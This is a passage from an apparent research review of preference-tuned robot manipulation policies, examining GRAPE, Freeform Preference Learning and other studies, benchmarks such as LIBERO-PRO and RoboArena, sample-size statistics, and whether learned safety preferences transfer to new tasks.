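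| Real arm, all 30 tasks | 32.3% | 39.3% | 50.3% |

On the real arm, GRAPE's average success rate was 18 percentage points above imitation and 11 above step-wise tuning. With unseen objects, it succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts, compared with 10 for imitation, a gain at least as large as the one on familiar tasks. In simulation, GRAPE helped least with unseen objects, which were three drinks cans. It improved success with two of them but reduced it from 38% to 32% with the Coke can, even though the arm grasped that can more often than before.

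The paper reports relative gains in success rate of 51.79% on familiar tasks and 58.20% on unseen ones. On familiar tasks, success rose from 45% to 67.5% on the real arm, a 50% gain, and from 28% to 43% in simulation, a 54% gain. The 51.79% figure is the average of these two gains. After tuning, the real arm still failed about half of all attempts.

Some of the "unseen" objects may also have appeared during tuning. They were absent from the demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues do not list the tasks used for tuning. In simulation, they collected 80 trajectories at five attempts per task, which implies 16 tasks, although the familiar set has only four. On the real arm, tuning covered ten pick-and-place tasks, compared with four in the familiar set. If tuning included some of the test objects, part of the gain on those objects came from practice rather than transfer.

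### Would extra attempts and success labels have been enough?

GRAPE gives the policy more experience than imitation does, and information about which attempts succeeded. To test whether these explain the gain, Zhang and colleagues paired random successful attempts with random failed ones, ignoring the other scores. Average success in simulation was 34.6% with the random pairs, compared with 29.5% for imitation and 43.1% for the full ranking. On unseen objects, success was 33.0% with the random pairs, almost the same as imitation's 32.7%, and 40.7% with the full ranking.

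This is the best evidence that GRAPE's ranking matters, but the full method may have had more pairs to learn from than random pairing did. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time fails all five attempts on about one task in six (0.7⁵ = 0.17). On those tasks, random pairing has no success to use, while the full ranking can still pair the best failure with the worst. The ranking also relied on the success flag, and average success fell to 34.4% without the flag. The study doesn't include a policy that only imitates the extra successful attempts.

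A preference loss can also help when nobody has judged any attempts. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, drew the path of upcoming movement onto images from existing demonstrations. The preferred action matched the drawn path, and the rejected action came from another demonstration. They then trained the policy to follow ordinary instructions without these paths. This raised OpenVLA's average success by 3.15% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. A related policy completed an average of 4.02 tasks instead of 3.87 in a simulated environment kept out of training. The rejected actions were suitable for other scenes, so the gain reflects the policy relying more on the camera image rather than learning a preferred way to move.

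If the ranking matters, a better judge might also improve the result. *ReAgent-V* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) follows GRAPE's approach but gets the scores from an AI critic that evaluates video. The system selects the relevant frames, and a model gives an initial answer about them. The critic then generates further questions to find possible errors, uses extra tools such as image analysers, and writes a report with a score. Zhou and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.8% when they use these scores to tune a VLA. However, the scores still come from an AI rather than a person, and a policy could learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, as policies did with Robometer and RoboReward.

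### What reduced the collisions?

GRAPE's safety experiment comes closer to testing a preference about how the arm moves. Zhang and colleagues changed the cost thresholds to give more weight to avoiding collisions with objects, and compared the resulting policy with one tuned for task completion.

| Policy | Collisions, real arm | Success, real arm | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
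|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| GRAPE tuned for completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| GRAPE tuned for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |

The paper reports a 37.44% reduction in collisions, which averages a 44% relative drop on the real arm (23.5 percentage points) and a 31% relative drop in simulation (20.5 percentage points).

Tuning for completion alone accounts for about three fifths of the drop in collisions on the real arm and a third of it in simulation, because a more competent arm bumps into fewer things. Adding the safety objective cut the collision rate by a further 9 points on the real arm and 13.5 in simulation, but lowered the success rate by about 4 to 6 points. The real arm still collided in three out of ten attempts.

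Zhang and colleagues do not report collisions separately for familiar and unseen objects, so the drop in the average could come entirely from familiar objects. They also used objects, not people, as obstacles.

### Letting people name what they care about

In Freeform Preference Learning, people judge trajectories on each criterion separately. The reward model takes the name of a criterion l as an input, so a single network can score all of them. It gives a score g to each stretch of the video from the start up to frame i, written o_{1:i}, and adds these up:

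$$r(\tau\,|\,l) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g(o_{1:i},\,l)$$

Training puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry model and sums the usual loss over every criterion a person judged. The network begins as a vision-language model, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar requests. People used 41 different labels for their criteria in the toast task, while the researchers set the criteria in advance for the other three real tasks.

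Torne and colleagues then train a policy whose written instruction includes the desired scores. During training, the instruction for each recorded trajectory lists the scores it received, in standard deviations from the average, such as 1.2 for speed and −0.8 for smoothness. The policy learns to reproduce the actions that received those scores, so clumsy recordings are also useful as examples of low scores. When the robot is in use, an engineer asks for high scores.

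The table gives success rates on a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task.

| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put a cube in the target bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, with extra labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
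| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The second row is the control that GRAPE lacks. Adding successful attempts to the demonstrations raised average success by 6 percentage points, while Freeform Preference Learning beat that method by 38 points. The cube task exaggerates the difference because it has three bowls, and policies that could not be steered towards a particular bowl placed the cube almost at random. Without that task, the gap is still about 33 points.

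The third row separates the effect of the criteria from the effect of having more labels. The policy in that row also took desired scores as input, but the scores came from a reward model trained on overall preferences. Torne and colleagues gave that model as many labels as the version with separate criteria, except in the shorts task, where collecting that many would have taken too long. The policy still did little better than imitation, so the gain on the real arm came from asking people more specific questions.

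In simulation, the results depended more on how the policy used the scores. In a task where the arm had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, separate criteria gave 84% success and overall preferences gave 79%, a difference well within the error. Imitation with added successes reached 9%. Success was 18% when the researchers kept the reward model with separate criteria but used its averaged scores to weight the training examples.

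### A combination absent from the data

Another simulated test is relevant to new objects, although it includes none. The arm had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The recordings showed both fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. Torne and colleagues then asked for fast placement on the right peg.

The policy with separate criteria applied what it had learned about speed at one peg to the other. It succeeded in every attempt and was faster than any of the right-peg recordings. It took about 35% less time than policies trained on overall preferences and 27% less than imitation.

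Keeping a preference with a new object requires a similar combination. Suppose an arm is trained on recordings of careful and careless movements with a knife, but only careless ones with scissors. To carry the scissors carefully, it would have to apply what it learned about care from the knife. The peg test suggests a policy can do this when it has separate scores for the manner and the target. However, the policy had practised with both pegs and received exact positions instead of camera images. The real tasks did not include held-out objects either, so the 38-point gain is not evidence of transfer to new ones.

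### Peeling unfamiliar produce

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did test a new kind of object in *How to Peel with a Knife*. They trained a Kinova arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes, with a separate policy for each. They first used imitation learning on 50 to 200 demonstrated strokes. People then scored each demonstration from 0 to 9 on the thickness of the peel in short segments and on its overall appearance. A score above 3 counted as success. Because people gave ratings rather than comparisons, the reward model learns to predict the rating and does not use the Bradley–Terry model.

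The tuning stage leaves the original policy fixed and trains a small network to correct its actions. If the policy would move the blade 2 millimetres and the person moved it 3, the network should add 1. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[w_t\,\big\|a_t^{\text{res}} - (a_t - a_t^{\text{base}})\big\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big\|a_t^{\text{res}}\big\|^2\Big], \qquad w_t \propto e^{\beta r_t}$$

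where a_t is the person's action, a_t^base the original policy's action and a_t^res the correction. The second term keeps corrections small. The weight w_t makes well-rated moments count more. With β at 2, for example, a moment with a reward of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5.

Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples (three to five of five trials) and from 80% to 100% on potatoes (four to five of five). The average quality score is a clearer indication of improvement, rising from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes. Extra attempts cannot explain this improvement, because tuning used the same demonstrations.

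Lin and colleagues did not include a control in which the correction network was trained with equal weights, which would show how much the ratings contributed. Some evidence suggests that the network alone was not enough. Success on apples fell to 40% when they tuned on thickness alone and to zero when they used only appearance. But thickness makes up 85% of the combined apple reward in most cases, so it is surprising that adding the remaining 15% raised success from 40% to 100%. More trials would be needed to show whether that difference is reliable.

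The paper's abstract reports average success rates of over 90% on unfamiliar produce, but the detailed results average 73%. The cucumber policy succeeded on 50% of trials with zucchini, the apple policy on 90% with pears, and the potato policy on 80% with daikon radishes.

Much of this transfer may come from the imitation stage. The cucumber policy had already reached 100% on cucumbers through imitation, and the researchers gave rating scales only for apples and potatoes, so preference tuning probably didn't contribute to the zucchini result. For pears and daikon, they did not compare the policy before and after tuning. Using greyscale instead of colour images raised success on potatoes from zero to 80%. Lin and colleagues suggest that greyscale makes the policy rely on shape instead of the skin's appearance, which would also help with a new vegetable.

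The policies transferred only between similar kinds of produce. The cucumber policy failed on apples, the apple policy on potatoes, and the potato policy on cucumbers. The researchers also wrote separate preference scales for apples and potatoes, so a peel slightly thicker than ideal earned 0.8 on an apple but 0.5 on a potato. A robot given a pear would have no scale for pears, and may need one that differs from the apple scale.

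### Folding clothes in a preferred style

People want clothes folded in different ways, so in cloth folding the preference defines the task. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) compared four preference losses with plain imitation on two real robot arms. The experiments covered three types of garment and three folding styles for each, with ten runs per policy. Each policy learned from 60 demonstrations of the preferred style. The preference methods also received 60 demonstrations of an unwanted style and started from a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of a third style.

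Each run scored between 0 and 1 depending on how many of the preferred style's steps the arms carried out correctly, so a neat fold in the wrong style would score badly. Averaged over the nine tasks, plain imitation scored 0.56 and direct preference optimisation 0.55. RKO did best, at 0.69. It labels each demonstration as good or bad instead of comparing demonstrations in pairs, and gives more weight to cases where good and bad demonstrations look alike. RKO was the only method to beat imitation on all nine tasks, while direct preference optimisation did worse than imitation on four.

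Scores varied widely between runs. Moletta and colleagues put the probability that RKO really outperforms imitation at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

The imitation policy also had a head start from a model trained on a separate folding task, although Moletta and colleagues found that this did not significantly improve its performance. However, only the preference methods received demonstrations of the unwanted style, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the preference loss from that of the extra data. Direct preference optimisation also received this data but brought no improvement on average, so the data alone did not guarantee one.

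All the tests used garments from the demonstrations. The robots learned each folding style on one type of garment and never had to fold another type in that style.

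## Which benchmark designs test transfer to new objects and environments?

Whether a benchmark can measure preference transfer depends on what its designers keep out of training, what they change in the test, and how they score the result. Many benchmarks now change the scene thoroughly, but nearly all score only whether the robot completes the task.

B-Pref, the benchmark with simulated judges, keeps nothing out. Lee and colleagues chose two walking tasks and two arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping a puck into a hole. Each algorithm trains on a task and takes its test on the same one. Only the judge varies, from one that always follows the true reward to five that each depart from it in a single way. For the walking tasks, the score is

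$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return after learning from preferences}}{\text{average return after learning from the true reward}}$$

A score of 0.8 means the robot earned 80% of the reward it would have earned if it had known the true reward. The arm tasks use success rate instead. These scores work well for comparing algorithms, and PEBBLE clearly beat an older method on the arm tasks, but they don't measure whether the arm could press a different button.

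### Changing the scene around a trained policy

SimplerEnv, the simulator in the GRAPE tests, is meant for policies trained on recordings from real robots. *E-TTS* (2026) describes two modes, both of which measure success. One makes the simulated scene look as much like the real one as possible, and the other varies the lighting, distractors and textures. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced SimplerEnv, reports that results in the simulator correlate strongly with results on real robots, including how much a policy's performance drops when the scene changes. For GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues had to add their own tests with unseen objects.

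SimplerEnv has no rule about training data, so a high score may not reflect transfer. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* by training a small policy for each task solely on 120 scripted demonstrations, recorded in the simulator under conditions close to those of the official test. The small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, while X-VLA, a model about 40 times the size of each and trained on a broad mix of robot data, succeeded in 92. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should either restrict the training data or require researchers to report how close their data is to the test.

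One study made small changes to SimplerEnv's block-stacking task, using only conditions that appear in the training data about as often as the official ones. The stronger policies could handle an instruction that reversed the two colours, but did much worse when the target block stood on another block instead of on the table. The benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policies may have acted as if every block were on the table.

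### How a policy can score over 90% by repeating motions

LIBERO is the most widely used of these benchmarks, and 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone. Its standard test uses the same objects, backgrounds and instructions as training, and moves the objects only slightly. Jiang and colleagues built a 90-million-parameter model that receives a task number instead of a written instruction. It scored between 92% and 100% on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, close to the best published results on three of them. On RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark with much more varied scenes, it scored 19%, while the best published result was 79%.

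Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *LIBERO-PRO* that some policies with high LIBERO scores had learned to repeat much the same movement even when the object or instruction changed. In one task, the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. It made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

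The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0, which both score over 90% on the standard test, dropped to zero when objects swapped places. π0.5, a later version of π0, still scored 38% on one group of tasks.

A year later, *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes a policy that does much better when objects move than the earlier policies that collapsed. The table shows success averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

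| What changes | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the objects | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Positions of the objects | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Task | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all five | 52% | 53% | 72% |

OpenVLA's average success rate was 52%, but it never succeeded when objects moved or the task changed. A policy that repeats its training motions can do well when only the colours or the wording change, because the same motions still work. Results for each kind of change are therefore more informative than the average.

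The 1% success rate for π0.5 on new tasks is probably too low. LIBERO-PRO's usual software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes, so a policy can receive the old instruction while the program checks for the new goal. π0.5 succeeded 26% of the time in an independent test that gave it the new instruction. Singh and Kanjilal also gave RageVLA the new instruction, so 26% is a fairer comparison for its 52% than 1% is.

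### What RageVLA learned, and what it did not

Singh and Kanjilal started with LIBERO's human demonstrations and generated about 130,000 more in simulation. They placed the objects and furniture at random positions and angles, moved tasks to other rooms and table surfaces, and reworded the instructions. One part of their system lists the positions of the objects in the camera image, and another uses that list and other inputs to choose the movements. The whole system has 0.21 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as π0.5.

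In a further test, the researchers moved the target object by set distances. When they moved it 28 centimetres along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%. When they moved it the same distance along the other axis, RageVLA succeeded in 49.5% and π0.5 in 7%, although a tenth of those attempts were impossible for any policy.

Singh and Kanjilal checked that RageVLA was using object positions by shuffling the positions in its list of objects while leaving the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though every object was in its original place. A policy that only repeated stored motions would not have been affected.

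RageVLA's training included objects all over the table, so the test positions were not very new to it. Its results show that varied training data, together with explicit positions, can prevent this kind of memorisation, but they do not test transfer to new kinds of object because the system recognises only the objects in LIBERO. It was also weaker than π0.5 when objects looked different, and Singh and Kanjilal had not varied colours or textures in training. All their results come from simulation and a single training run.

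### One change at a time, then several

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven factors separately, which shows where a policy is weak. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, scored 97% on the original tasks, 92% with a new background, 60% with the camera moved and 37% when the arm started from a different pose. Several policies' scores changed little when other objects were added to the scene but a lot when the target was moved.

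Separate tests can also show that a policy scored well for the wrong reason. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 16 points, but further tests by Fei and colleagues showed that the policy had mostly ignored the instruction. When they removed it entirely, the success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed, and when they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero.

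Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3% for a policy trained only on standard LIBERO. In the same comparison, OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% and the original OpenVLA 15.6%. Published averages are higher for π0.5 (85.7%) and VLANeXt, another recent VLA (83.9%). However, VLANeXt's designers tried many versions and chose the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus, which reduces its value as a held-out test.

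A robot in a new shop will face several changes at once. Suppose a policy succeeds at rate s₀ with no change, s_A with change A and s_B with change B. If the two changes do not make each other worse, then

$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A \, s_B}{s_0}$$

Fei and colleagues define a "compositionality gap" that is zero in exactly this case and negative if the combination does extra harm.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes 22 changes made before an attempt starts and 20 that happen during it, such as an object moving while the arm reaches for it. π0.5 scored 93.3% with no change, 70.0% with one particular change and 92.5% with another. If the two changes affected success independently, π0.5 would be expected to score 69.4% with both, but it scored 12.5%. Four other policies also dropped to between 9% and 13%.

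That result may partly reflect the test itself. There are eight test tasks, and 12.5% is exactly one in eight, so combining the changes may have made the other seven impossible for any policy. The researchers reviewed 1,648 changed tasks by hand, but these appear to include only tasks with a single change. A benchmark that combines changes should also check that a person or a planner can still complete each task.

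π0.5 averaged 66.7% across single changes made before an attempt and 73.8% across those made during one. The best averages among the 17 policies were 71.2% and 81.8%, respectively. After extra training on eight tasks with five kinds of disturbance, π0.5's average success under those disturbances on held-out tasks rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two thirds of that gain came from obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. Success with a changed camera reached only 21%. The extra training included all five kinds of disturbance, so the experiment does not show how the policy would handle an unfamiliar one.

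### Successful attempts can also get worse

In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) looked only at successful attempts in LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. They measured how long each attempt took, how far the arm and gripper moved, and how jerky the motion was (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes).

When the camera moved, π0.5 and VLANeXt had similar success rates on one group of tasks (69.7% and 68.0%). Compared with the original camera, π0.5's successful attempts took 22.5% longer and had 24.1% more jerk, while VLANeXt's took 4.2% longer and had 3.2% more jerk. One of π0.5's attempts counted as a success even though the arm dropped a bowl and picked it up again.

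Larger losses in success tended to come with larger changes in behaviour across 63 combinations of policy, task group and change. The correlations were moderate (0.40 to 0.56 for most measures), so the success rate is an unreliable guide to how the robot moves.

Measuring only successful attempts can make a policy look better when it has become worse. If a change makes it harder to recover from a bad grasp, clumsy attempts that used to succeed will now fail and drop out of the average. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason why behaviour sometimes became more consistent after a change.

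These measures also do not reflect what people want. An arm that takes a longer path to keep scissors away from a laptop would score worse on duration and distance, even though its user might prefer that path.

### People comparing policies in many places

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tests for the same type of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table. Each evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two policies from nearly the same starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. They then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred and explained why in writing.

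The researchers collected 612 of these comparisons between seven policies. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, which is clearly not true here. If a task is too hard, both policies fail and the comparison reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore use

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big)$$

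θ is a policy's general ability, τ_t is the difficulty of tasks of type t, and ψ adjusts for a policy being unusually good or bad at that type. ν_t is the share of comparisons that belong to type t. Each term resembles the chance that A succeeds and B fails. Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0 and neither has an adjustment. On tasks with a difficulty of 0.5, the term is 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39. With a difficulty of 5, it is only 0.02, because A will probably fail too. The method estimates the types of task and their difficulty from the preferences alone.

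To check RoboArena's ranking, Atreya and colleagues ran every policy on every task, 4,284 attempts in total. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the result of this full test than the ranking from a conventional evaluation in one place with the same number of attempts.

Comparisons like these add variety because each evaluator chooses the objects, lighting and layout. People can also notice problems that an automatic score misses, such as an arm that slams a cup down. But the evaluators decided for themselves what "better" meant, so a vote may reflect whether the robot completed the task, how it did so, or both. The preferred policy may also have performed poorly, only less so than the other. The progress scores help show how much of the task each policy completed, but there is no separate score for how it did the task.

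### Benchmarks that score how a task is done

A few recent studies score preferences separately. In a household benchmark from *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025), people rate from 0 to 10 how well a picture of the finished scene matches a stated preference, such as laying everything flat instead of stacking it. This works for preferences about the result, but the picture doesn't show how the arm moved.

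*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) checks whether a policy follows a preference by measuring the robot's motion. For clearance, the simulated robot is asked either to go directly to its goal or to make a detour of 20 to 25 centimetres, and a program measures how far its path deviates from a straight line. The proposed method followed the requested option in 75% of attempts and completed the task in 82%. Ordinary fine-tuning completed the task in 85% of attempts but followed the requested option in only 57%. Ranking the methods by task completion alone would put them in the wrong order for someone who cares about clearance. However, deviation from a straight line is only a proxy for clearance, because an arm can make a wide detour on the wrong side and pass closer to the object it should avoid.

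The most complete design is from Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*. It has 37 preferences, which cover how the arm moves, how it handles an item and which item it chooses. For example, the arm may have to put a mug on a table while avoiding the stove, or pick up the mug by its handle. Each attempt n gets a preference label d_n of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. The satisfaction score is

$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} I_n\, d_n$$

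where I_n is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it did not.

Without extra training, π0.5 completed nearly all the tasks but mostly did not follow the preferences. It completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion, with a satisfaction score of 24.4%, and 100% of the tasks with a preference about handling, with a satisfaction score of 25%. Both satisfaction scores are a quarter of the success rate, which is what a policy would score if every successful attempt received a label of 1/4.

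After training on demonstrations that followed the preferences, π0.5 completed 85% of the tasks in familiar layouts, with a satisfaction score of 82%. In new layouts, success fell to 37% and satisfaction to 28%. Most of the drop in satisfaction came from failed tasks, but the robot also followed the preference less closely when it succeeded. Average satisfaction among successful attempts (satisfaction divided by success) fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Results were also far below those in familiar layouts when both the layout and the task were new.

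Li and colleagues got better results when they spread the same number of demonstrations over more layouts. Including demonstrations without a preference in the same layouts also helped, perhaps because the policy could then separate the preference from the scene.

In LIBERO-PeRM, the robot is told the preference in words and learns from demonstrations, so the benchmark does not test what a robot can infer from comparisons. All attempts run in simulation and are scored by a program.

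| Benchmark | Kept out of training | What changes | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref | Nothing | The simulated judge | Reward or success |
| SimplerEnv | No fixed rule | Lighting, distractors, textures | Success |
| LIBERO-PRO | Changed versions of familiar tasks | Look, positions, wording, task, surroundings | Success |
| LIBERO-Plus | Changed versions of familiar tasks | Camera, arm pose, layout, wording, light, background, image noise | Success |
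| LIBERO-Pro2.0 | Eight tasks, for policies trained on its data | 42 changes before or during an attempt | Success |
| RoboArena | No fixed rule | Whatever the evaluator chooses | Progress and overall preference |
| LIBERO-PeRM | Layouts and tasks | Layout, task, preference | Success and preference |

No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to score whether a robot manipulates held-out kinds of object in the way people prefer. The Cornell checkout experiments did score the manner of manipulation after a change of object, environment or both, but they were a single study that used a motion planner, not a shared benchmark for today's policies.

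### What a better test would include

A benchmark for preference transfer should hold out whole categories of objects from training. LIBERO-PRO's object test changes only colour, texture and size. For a checkout arm trained on knives, that is like testing it with a longer knife. A harder test would train the arm on knives and keep all scissors, peelers and skewers for testing. It should use several items from each category, because one pair of scissors may happen to be easy to grip.

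The test should then change one thing at a time before combining changes. Pairing a familiar and a new object with a familiar and a new counter gives four conditions. Researchers can use the formula for combined changes to check whether the new object and new counter together reduce performance more than their separate effects predict.

It also needs the same policy from before preference tuning, tested in every condition. Suppose tuning raises the share of attempts in the preferred manner from 40% to 80% at the first counter, and the tuned policy manages 45% at the new one. That may look like more than half of the original result. But if the untuned policy already managed 40% at the new counter, the share of the gain that transferred is

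$$\frac{45 - 40}{80 - 40} = 12.5\%$$

A second baseline should imitate the extra successful attempts without using the preferences, as in Torne and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the gain may come from the extra practice rather than the preferences.

People should judge the motions again in the new setting. The old reward model's scores are unreliable because the policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors. A fixed rule can also be wrong for a new object, as when people want a thinner peel on one vegetable than on another. Researchers could run RoboArena's blind comparisons on the tuned and untuned policies, asking evaluators separately which did the task better and which moved in the preferred way.

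The results should also include failed attempts, since it matters whether a failed attempt violated a safety constraint. LIBERO-PeRM gives every failure a satisfaction score of zero, so an arm that drops the scissors while staying well clear of a laptop scores the same as one that hits the laptop and then drops them.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 12 of 30 attempts. Its observed success rate is 40%, but its true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

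$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 successes in 30 attempts, the interval runs from about 25% to 58%. For 48 successes in 120 attempts, it runs from 32% to 49%, about half as wide with four times as many attempts. GRAPE's 21 successes in 40 attempts with unseen objects are compatible with a true rate between 38% and 67%.

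*ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following and generalisation, reports these intervals beside its results. With 100 attempts per task, a score of 52% has an interval from 42.3% to 61.5%. Even with zero successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The same calculation applies to safety, so 100 attempts without a collision do not show that collisions never happen.

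Comparing two policies takes fewer attempts if both start from the same positions and the researchers publish each result. For one task with S starting positions, the test that Jiang and colleagues use reduces to

$$Z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\dfrac{S}{S-1}\left(m - \dfrac{d^2}{S}\right)}}$$

where d is the difference in successes and m is the number of starting positions at which only one of the policies succeeded. A value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose one policy succeeds from 80 of 100 positions and another from 86. If the second succeeds everywhere the first does and from six more positions, then m is 6 and Z is 2.5, which is good evidence that it is better. If the second succeeds from 20 positions where the first fails but fails from 14 where the first succeeds, then m is 34 and Z is only 1.0. The averages are the same in both cases.

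Most papers publish only averages. From these, Jiang and colleagues could prove a significant improvement for only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv. Many of the other improvements may be real, but the published numbers are not enough to tell.

More attempts with the same object do not solve every problem. If a robot makes ten attempts with each of three pairs of scissors, its results will depend partly on those three pairs. With k attempts per object and a correlation of ρ between attempts with the same object, n attempts are worth about

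$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 30 attempts are worth only about five for predicting how the arm will do with other scissors. One attempt with each of 30 different pairs would be worth the full 30.

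## Does a learned preference for staying clear of people survive a change of task?

A robot can learn exactly how much people dislike a close pass and still pass too close when its task changes, because a large enough gain on something else outweighs that dislike, as in the Cornell robots' weighted sum. Nobody appears to have used preferences to teach an arm to stay clear of people on one task and then measured its clearance on another. The Cornell tasks included knives and hot drinks near people, but the transfer results average over all types of task. The closest evidence comes from simulated robots that avoid hazards or obey speed limits.

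### When the detour costs more

Suppose an arm carrying a knife loses 1 point for every second it takes and 5 points for passing close to a shopper. At the first counter, going around the shopper takes 3 extra seconds. In a new task, it takes 8 extra seconds because the arm also has to go around a conveyor belt.

| | First task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the detour | 3 | 8 |
| Penalty for a close pass | 5 | 5 |
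| Choice with the penalty | Detour | Close pass |
| Choice with a fixed limit on distance | Detour | Detour |

The penalty of 5 may fit the labels from the first counter perfectly. The detour there scores 2 points more than the close pass, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose it 88% of the time. With the same scoring, the model predicts that people choose the close pass 95% of the time in the new task, but no one has collected labels for that task. If people always chose the detour at the first counter, a penalty of 50 would fit better than one of 5, and settings such as a cap on the scores would determine where training stops.

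An engineer can instead treat clearance as a limit, and look for the highest task reward among the policies that respect it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{violations}] \le b$$

If b is zero, the arm goes around the shopper however long the detour is, and if there is no clear path, it has to wait or give up. If b is above zero, the limit holds only on average, so the arm may still pass close now and then.

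Training often enforces such a limit with an adjustable penalty λ for each violation. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit, so in the new task it would increase from 5 to above 8. That increase requires further training on the new task, whereas the penalty in a finished reward model stays at 5. GRAPE's safety objective was also a penalty with a fixed weight, and its arm still collided in three out of ten attempts.

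### Users with different goals and shared standards

People who want different things from a robot may still agree on what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract this shared standard from a crowd's preference labels and apply it to new tasks. They write the reward behind user z's labels as

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

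where s is the situation and a the action. The first part reflects the user's own goal. The second is −K for anything unsafe and zero otherwise, and it is the same for everyone.

The first theorem gives a condition under which one reward model, trained on everyone's labels, learns the shared standard. Suppose a trajectory has L steps and the user's own reward at each step is between -R and R. An unsafe trajectory can then beat a safe one by at most 2LR on the user's own goal. If K is greater than 2LR, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and with unlimited labels the reward model scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

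The experiments do not meet this condition. In a task called Reach, the robot earns 1 point for each step at its target and the labels compare clips of 16 steps, so the theorem requires K to be above 32. Lin and Brown set K to 10 because larger penalties made it much harder for the robot to explore. A clip that crosses a hazard for one step therefore loses only 10 points. If the shortcut gives the robot 12 more steps at the target, the simulated user still prefers that clip by 2 points, so the detour problem also occurs in the labels. The simulated user still rejects many unsafe clips because they contain several violations, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

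The second theorem concerns what else the reward model learns. With unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks trajectories by how often each would win against all the others, averaged over users. A group that supplies most of the labels can therefore impose its own goals. For n trajectories, the model's ranking matches that group's ranking completely if the group's share p of the labels satisfies

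$$p > \frac{n-1}{N+n}$$

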